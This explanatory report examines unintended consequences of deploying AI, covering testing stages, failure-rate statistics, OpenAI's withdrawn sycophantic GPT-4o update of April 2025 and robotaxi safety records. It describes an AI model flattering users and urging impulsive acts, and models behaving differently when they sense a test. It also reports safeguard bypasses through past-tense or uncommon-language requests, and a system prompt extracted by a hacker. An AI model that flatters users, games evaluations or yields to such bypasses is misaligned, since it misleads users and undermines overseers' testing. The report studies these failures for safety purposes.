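# Unintended consequences of deploying advanced AI, and what testing and caution can catch

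## What unintended consequences are and how developers look for them

An unintended consequence of an AI system is an effect that its developers neither aimed at nor planned for, whether or not they could have foreseen it. In 1936, the sociologist Robert K. Merton analysed unintended consequences as a general feature of purposeful action, and listed ignorance and mistaken analysis among their causes. Some unintended effects are welcome. Aspirin, for example, is a painkiller that also helps to prevent heart attacks. With AI, the worry is about harmful effects, especially those that nobody notices until many people already use the system.

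Deliberate misuse is a separate subject from unintended consequences, although the definition, taken literally, covers both. When a swindler uses a chatbot to write to pensioners, the chatbot's maker does not intend the fraud, but the swindler does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes a similar division. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (the system invents facts, gives bad advice or escapes human control) and systemic risks, which arise from wide use across society, such as lost jobs or weakened judgement. Unintended consequences belong with the malfunctions and systemic risks. The categories overlap, since a swindler often succeeds only because a safeguard is flawed. For example, researchers have bypassed a model's safety training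 just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. That flaw is an unintended consequence, even though exploiting it is misuse.

### Where the surprises come from

Developers train AI systems on a measurable stand-in for helpfulness because they cannot write "be helpful" into a training program. Training then makes the system better at the stand-in. For example, a help-desk assistant rewarded for closing tickets could learn to close them without solving anything. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have a similar gap from the start. Bengio and colleagues point out that the models' basic training objective is to predict the next word, while the product is supposed to give people accurate and useful information, and these aims only partly overlap.

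A system can also encounter conditions that its testers never tried. For example, a dictation program that did well in quiet offices mishears drug names in an ambulance. Similarly, users can sometimes get around a language model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data.

Scale can also expose failures that testing misses. Suppose a cookery assistant recommends a poisonous mushroom once in ten million answers. It will probably pass every test its makers can run, but if it gives fifty million answers a day, about five will contain the mistake. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this pattern in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. A freshly trained language model often produces undesirable text, so developers train it further until such text becomes improbable. Testers then hardly ever see the bad outputs, but a large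 enough public still will.

The last source is people, who change their behaviour in response to the system. For example, pharmacists might check every dose a program suggests in its first month but stop checking by the sixth. More of the program's errors would then reach patients, even though it is as accurate as before. Testing the program alone cannot detect this effect, because only the pharmacists' behaviour has changed. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly is called automation bias. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of it in work done with generative AI, but note that few studies have followed users over long periods.

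### The usual order of checks

Large developers look for unintended consequences in roughly the same order, starting with inexpensive, private checks and moving towards ones that expose the public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, listed its checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it published after withdrawing an update. Governments have begun to write such lists too. The Australian government, for example, tells agencies in *Statement 30* of its AI standard to test for both intended and unintended consequences.

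Developers first run offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions or scenarios without real users. OpenAI uses them to assess mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Developers can put the same questions to the old and new versions, so they can quickly spot a lost ability. But results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Some tests do not measure what they are meant to measure, because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Tests that do measure the right thing can still miss harm. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while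 their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues add that the prompts in such tests cover too few uses and are deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. Models can also often tell that they are being tested. A model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. A model with this belief may behave differently, so good behaviour in a test it has recognised is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

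Expert testing and red-teaming rely on people instead of a fixed list of questions. Red-teamers try to make the system fail, while other experts talk to it for hours and judge whether something seems off, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". People can notice faults that nobody has written a test for, and a single success by a red-teamer shows that a failure is possible. But because red-teamers are trying to cause failures, the share of their attempts that succeed does not show how often ordinary conversations will go wrong. This kind of testing also carries a risk, since finding out whether a model can do something dangerous may require asking it to try.

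Next, the company's own staff use the system in their daily work. Long sessions with real files and deadlines reveal faults that a ten-minute test does not. But employees of an AI company are not typical users. They know how such systems fail, and few of them will ask the new version whether to stop taking their medication. Internal use can also have unintended consequences of its own, before any public launch. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading companies have systems in-house that are more capable than anything they sell.

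Up to this point, only the company's own staff and perhaps some outside red-teamers have used the system. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on engineering such software, cites an interview study whose title gives a practitioner's view that "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". A cautious intermediate step is shadow deployment, in which the new version receives live requests and developers log its answers, but users see only the old version's answers. This poses no risk to users, but it can't show how they would react to the new answers.

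Developers first see users' reactions in a small trial, usually an A/B test, where they give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measures pick up what many people like or dislike straight away. They are bad at detecting harms that people enjoy, harms that take months to appear, and problems that affect one user in ten thousand, which barely change the average. OpenAI has also announced an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which interested users give direct feedback before launch. This should produce more detailed complaints than ratings do, but the volunteers may not resemble the people most at risk.

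A staged rollout then gives the system to more users, places or tasks step by step, with a check before each step. Engineers call the early, small step a canary release. *Statement 35* of the Australian standard requires government agencies to use phased rollouts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents (AI models that act through tools, such as running code or using websites, over many steps), recommends deciding in advance which signals should trigger a retreat, such as an alert about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool use. A staged rollout limits how many people a common, fast-acting failure can hurt, but a harm that takes three months to develop will pass through a series of two-week stages undetected. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that engineers developed the method for ordinary software, and that the requests sent to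 an AI model may change while engineers are still comparing results. For example, a homework helper's good behaviour in exam season may not predict how it will behave in August.

Monitoring continues after everyone has the system, and it is the only check that can cover the whole range of actual use. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that developers record the exact version of the model and its instructions, every tool call with its permission checks, and every occasion when a person approved an action or took over. The same survey warns that these logs can themselves leak private data. Monitoring detects a harm only after somebody has suffered it, and it misses anything that leaves no mark in the logs, such as a pharmacist no longer checking the dose.

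Rollback, which means withdrawing a new version and returning to the previous one, mainly shortens failures rather than finding them. Developers have to prepare for it because a model depends on data pipelines and other components that have changed along with it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* calls for developers to record the whole configuration and restore it together. Rollback also takes time, and in April 2025 OpenAI needed about 24 hours to complete one. It cannot undo what users have already done on the model's advice. Developers cannot roll back open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because they cannot recall the copies.

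### What a clean test record proves

If a developer runs all the private tests and sees no failure, statisticians can use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the true failure rate could still be.

Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one test. The probability that it passes one test is then 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. When p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable stroke of luck. The convention is to call the luck too remarkable once its probability falls below 5%, so the limiting value of p solves

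(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, so a system with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

Medicine has long used the rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths or no complications in more than 30 patients. They pointed out that a complication absent from a series may still occur in the next patient. In drug safety, regulators expect companies to use the rule when a side effect has not appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

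If a chatbot has passed 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At a billion replies a day, that rate would mean up to 300,000 failures daily. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion replies a day, the limit would be 750,000 failures.

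It is an upper limit, however, not a forecast, and the true number may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% limit to be conservative can lead to errors in further calculations. The paper recommends starting from an explicit prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests. But priors that all sound neutral give different answers. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, 10,000 clean tests lead to an expected rate of about 0.01%, or 100,000 failures a day. Another standard "neutral" prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that from the same test results. Outside knowledge, such as how often the previous version failed, would help in choosing a prior.

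When the rule fails, it is usually because one of its assumptions is false. It assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 questions worded 100 ways each, and the system treats all wordings of a question alike, the developer has effectively run 100 tests and the limit is 3%, a hundred times higher. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which offline evaluations generally do not. Extra-hard questions might make the limit too pessimistic for the failures that the testers had in mind, but the limit does not apply to situations that nobody tested. Evaluation awareness also makes tests less like real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish the two.

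The system must also stay the same, because a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. OpenAI released five major updates to one ChatGPT model in about a year, each combining many smaller adjustments. Presumably for this sort of reason, *Statement 35* asks agencies to understand what happens when a supplier updates a model automatically and whether they can switch the updates off.

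The estimate also assumes that somebody recognises each failure when it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to check how thoroughly researchers looked and how long they followed their patients whenever a study reports "no adverse effects". If the graders of the 10,000 chatbot tests spot only half of the failures, the ceiling doubles to 0.06%, or 600,000 failures a day.

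More testing lowers the upper limit on the failure rate, but slowly. To bring that limit down to one failure a day at a billion replies a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, or three days of full public use. A rare failure is one whose rate is so low that a test of practical size will probably not contain it, and a small user trial does little better. If something goes wrong once in a million replies, a trial of 100,000 replies has roughly a 10% chance of including an instance. The same calculation, with miles in place of replies, determines how far driverless cars must travel before their safety record means much. Some methods can estimate rates too low to measure by counting failures in a test sample. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* used 8 million texts generated by a small model to study outputs with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred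 trillion. But such methods require the developer to specify in advance what kind of output to look for.

So caution has to come partly from something other than tests, and it has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. A developer faces a smaller version of this dilemma at every launch, because another month of checks keeps a useful product from its users and may let a less careful rival take the market. A slow release delays the product but gives the developer more information, and a reversible one limits how long a mistake lasts, but neither helps much if the first failure cannot be undone. Developers therefore have to decide when testing is enough, when a release must be slow or reversible, and when a system should not be given the decision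 at all.

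## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. Researchers call this sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with people, praises them or endorses their feelings when it should correct them. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

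OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started almost at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

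Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported the wording that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted: the old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A new prompt is quick to install but changes a model's behaviour less than retraining does, so OpenAI began the full rollback on Monday 28 April. It took about a day.

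The rollback did not end the flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, and Altman conceded publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The late March version remained the default until August.

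### How training produced the flattery

After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

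The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Let w be the weight on users' ratings and 1 − w the weight on the primary signal. The total scores are

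candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The flattering answer scores higher once w is above one third. If w starts at 0.10 and one change adds 0.15, w becomes 0.25 and the candid answer still scores higher. A second change of the same size also passes when engineers test it alone. With both changes, w is 0.40, so training favours the flattering answer.

This explanation requires users' ratings to favour flattery, and the evidence for that is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, the more agreeable answer won 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one won 20%. The rest were ties. Much of this preference was harmless, because it appeared where the user was right. But when users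 made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap grew from about 9 percentage points to 23. In a collection that sampled annotators from five countries, the less agreeable answer to such claims won slightly more often. The result therefore depends on who gives the ratings and how researchers ask for them. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are probably closer to the Chatbot Arena votes, since both come from ordinary users judging answers to their own questions.

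ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in a somewhat artificial setting. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### Why the checks passed

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

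The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested whether a model might help malicious users, but they also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. Neither category includes a chatbot praising a user's bad business plan.

In the A/B test that followed, a candidate that staff called HH did best. Users preferred its answers, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were also more likely to return to it daily. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI by then.

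Only the expert testers objected. OpenAI's review says that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too prone to prolong conversations and validate users. They also report that staff opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI's decision-makers favored the good metrics over the testers' impressions. The company has since called this the wrong decision. It's harder to say how unreasonable it was at the time, because the review does not report how often testers had disliked updates that turned out fine.

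### Why approval misses a fault that people enjoy

User ratings work well for catching faults that annoy people. If a model writes broken code, the user finds out and presses thumbs-down. But a user who enjoys undeserved praise may press thumbs-up, so flattery can raise a model's ratings instead of lowering them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found this pattern in ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a fantasy of persecution. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement, often because they had come to regret it. Users can give a low rating for a harm only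 if they notice it, and someone who has adopted a false belief usually hasn't noticed. The study could not test how the same users would have rated a more candid answer.

An experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, comes closer to doing so. They gave different instructions to versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version. On average, participants rated the version told to put accuracy first 3.66 out of 5 for respectfulness, and the most flattering version 4.47. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The accurate version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, and the most flattering version 9%. The participants never saw this test, so they were not knowingly choosing falsehoods, and they may have disliked the accurate version's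 tone more than its disagreement.

But more flattery does not always mean more approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices about things like investments and charitable giving, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. People found a chatbot with extra flattery slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Perhaps ordinary models already flatter about as much as most people like.

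If so, HH's success in the A/B test needs another explanation. HH also contained improvements in science and coding, and an A/B test compares whole versions. A thumbs-up for a correct proof counts the same as one for a compliment, so users may have preferred HH despite some of its flattery. Time may also have mattered, because praise that pleases people at first can annoy them within days. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

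### What OpenAI changed, and what researchers measured later

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give expert testers more say. It also promised to treat personality problems, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

Outsiders can see some of this. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was the first big test. OpenAI scored its answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model on prepared conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. In October the company added emotional reliance to its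 standard pre-release tests. It now describes even modest style changes in its *Model Release Notes*. The promise to block launches is harder to check, because the public does not see blocked launches.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training a model against measured flattery might teach it to avoid flattery only "when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the new model, accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement in the short term but warns that users may stop noticing it. A low score from OpenAI's grader could mean either less flattery or flattery that is harder to detect, so outside measurements are useful.

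Two studies show that the problem has persisted. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and there has been no significant trend since 2024. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini, without any special instructions, agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a model unaffected by those opinions. These results do not contradict OpenAI's figures, which measure flattery in everyday conversations rather than slanted arguments or agreement. GPT-5 may well flatter users much less while still favoring their views.

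It is less clear how much damage the remaining sycophancy does. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected sycophantic advice to push people further in the direction they already leaned. In the experiment, people who started on opposite sides instead ended up closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, apparently because even slanted advice contained useful information. This benefit largely disappeared with the extra-flattering chatbot. But these were brief conversations about one decision at a time, and the cases that worried OpenAI's critics involved people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day.

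OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to go too far in reducing sycophancy. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend, so the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer. It reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests, according to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on its developer forum. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

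### Harm that builds slowly

Users noticed the April update's flattery within a weekend because it was absurd. A chatbot that gradually draws a lonely person away from friends, or encourages a delusion over several weeks, does not produce a burst of complaints. OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

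In October 2025 the company published its first estimates, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, which gives these numbers of people:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
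| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The numbers cannot be added up, because one person may appear in several rows. They also depend on an automated search for something rare, which easily produces false alarms. If 700 of a million users had signs of psychosis or mania, a search that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so most of its flags would be false alarms. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

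The estimates do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. With so many users, some will be in crisis whatever the chatbot does, and some may turn to it because they are in crisis. The figures also come from after the switch to GPT-5, so they don't measure the effect of the April update. But they cover only one week, and far more people could have a crisis over a year. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since by some estimates 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

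An A/B test would miss such harm because it affects such small shares of users. Suppose a new version raised the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.08%. In a trial with 100,000 people in each group, about 70 people on the old version and 80 on the new one would be expected to show these signs. Chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about 12, so nobody could tell from the trial that the new version was worse. Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean 80,000 more people with these signs every week.

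OpenAI had some evidence about the slow effects of chatbot use before the April update. In late 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 recruits for a month of daily use. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have led to heavy use, or heavy use to loneliness. Either way, the finding was a reason to be cautious about choosing a version partly because people came back to it more often.

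Journalists and lawyers have since identified some possible cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had taken his own life on 11 April that year, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Raine had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and died two weeks before the update, so the update played no part in his death.

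By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Eight US states had also sued the company in October, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The claims in these suits are allegations. To prove that ChatGPT caused a death, a family has to show what would have happened without it, which is difficult when the person was already in distress.

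OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still reach it through the company's programming interface. OpenAI (2026) cited improvements in newer models and low demand, since only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but did not mention the lawsuits. The retirement distressed people, and some tried to build their own copies, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The rollback in April 2025 came only days after the update and mostly brought relief, but after more than a year, withdrawing the model itself harmed the people most attached to it.

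### Whether users had to be the test

OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. This is part of a broader argument that developers learn from releasing their models. The argument is somewhat persuasive here, because OpenAI had not foreseen how many people would come to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

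But those people had not agreed to be test subjects. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, did not announce it in advance, and explained too little about the changes in its release notes. Naveed and Fain, who also exposed people to flattering chatbots, needed approval from an ethics board first. Their participants gave informed consent, earned about $20 an hour and could leave at any time, and the chatbots would discuss only a few harmless topics. Software companies change their products constantly and could argue that they cannot ask for consent each time, which is more reasonable for a new menu than for a change in how a chatbot answers someone who is thinking of stopping their medication.

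The argument from real use is also weak when a company already knows about the fault. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested an earlier model around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers about suicide and eating disorders. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI could have tested HH for flattery with prepared questions or replayed conversations, without exposing any users to it.

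Rare and slow harms are harder to catch. The month-long study with MIT shows that researchers can study emotional effects in volunteers. But if 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a group of 981 volunteers will on average include fewer than one such person.

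## Driverless taxis and the miles needed to prove them safe

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Developers can detect its worst failures more easily than OpenAI could detect its chatbot's flattery, because a crash leaves dents, injuries and usually a police report. But fatal crashes are rare per mile, even with human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet could therefore drive for years without a death and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

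### How far a test fleet would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how many miles would be enough. Their simplest sum is the rule of three with miles in place of tests. After n miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is about 3/n, and the developer has to bring it down to the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile:

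n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 self-driving cars, and its fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009. The 12.5-year estimate assumes that nobody dies. By the same standard, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Every death counts, regardless of who caused it, because the human figure includes every death too.

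All this would show only that the car is no worse than people. To prove a modest improvement, the fleet must drive much further. Suppose the car's true rate is 20% lower than the human one, at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. A count of rare events typically varies by chance by about its own square root, and the difference in deaths has to stand out from that variation. Kalra and Paddock asked for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which means the difference must be about 2.5 times the chance variation. This takes roughly 11 billion miles, over which human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. The difference is 25, about 2.5 times the square root of 99. The hundred cars would need more than 500 years to drive that far.

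| What the developer wants to show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries | Miles, for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one (no failures allowed) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

So a company can establish its injury rate by driving, but it can hardly establish its death rate that way. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on a fixed death rate for human drivers. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved.

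### An older result from aircraft software

Aircraft engineers had already faced a more extreme version of this problem. A common target for flight-control software is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion hours without a failure to show that the software meets this target. That would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish such rates.

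They also rejected using two separately written programs to get around this problem. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. To confirm that the failures are independent, engineers would have to measure how often both programs fail together, which is too rare to measure.

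Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A year without a failure therefore gives only even odds of a second, unless the tester knows something else about the system.

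That other knowledge can make a large difference. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) considered an engineer who is 90% confident before any road test that a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. They assumed, pessimistically, that if the engineer is wrong, the car is only just worse than a human, because that is the hardest case to rule out. To become 95% confident, the engineer has to go from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 19 to 1. That is a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An engineer who starts at 10% confidence needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. After 275 million miles without a death, the first engineer would be more than 99% confident and the second about 68%.

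The hard part is justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop could justify it, because engineers can verify such software by conventional methods. Engineers cannot yet use those methods to verify the machine-learning systems that recognise pedestrians and plan the route.

### How Waymo expanded in stages

Google's project became Waymo, which now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo exposed the public to its cars gradually rather than driving 275 million miles before carrying passengers.

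Simulation is the cheapest stage of testing. In one study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software can avoid crashes caused by human mistakes, but such crashes contain few examples of mistakes that only a computer would make.

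The company also tests its cars on closed courses and then on public roads, where a trained operator sits ready to take over. After a takeover, engineers can work out what the car would have done alone. Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of Waymo's takeover records and warned against treating a falling takeover rate as proof of safety. A developer under pressure to report few takeovers may focus on lowering the number rather than on making the car safer, and operators who have come to trust an improving car may react too late.

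Waymo launched a commercial taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, at first with operators on board, and opened driverless rides to the general public there in 2020. It later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Public rides on freeways, where crashes happen at much higher speeds, came late. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo's cars had driven on California's freeways for years before the company offered public rides on them in November 2025. A year later, Waymo served 15 cities, with freeway rides in five areas.

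### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it publishes the results next to a human benchmark:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

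In whole numbers, Waymo had about 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, and about 183 with any injury where it predicts 1,024.

Critics whom the Los Angeles Times consulted, in a report summarised by Quartz, rightly object that such counts are small, but luck is a poor explanation for the gap between Waymo's three serious crashes and the benchmark. A true rate that would normally produce nine serious crashes over this distance would still be 84% below the benchmark, and at that rate Waymo would have had three or fewer only about one time in fifty.

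Waymo's researchers compare its cars with a human benchmark, which they build from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. This weighting matters because the benchmark's rate of serious crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven cars, while a collision with a robotaxi usually involves only one Waymo. They also raise the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes the human record look a little better than it is.

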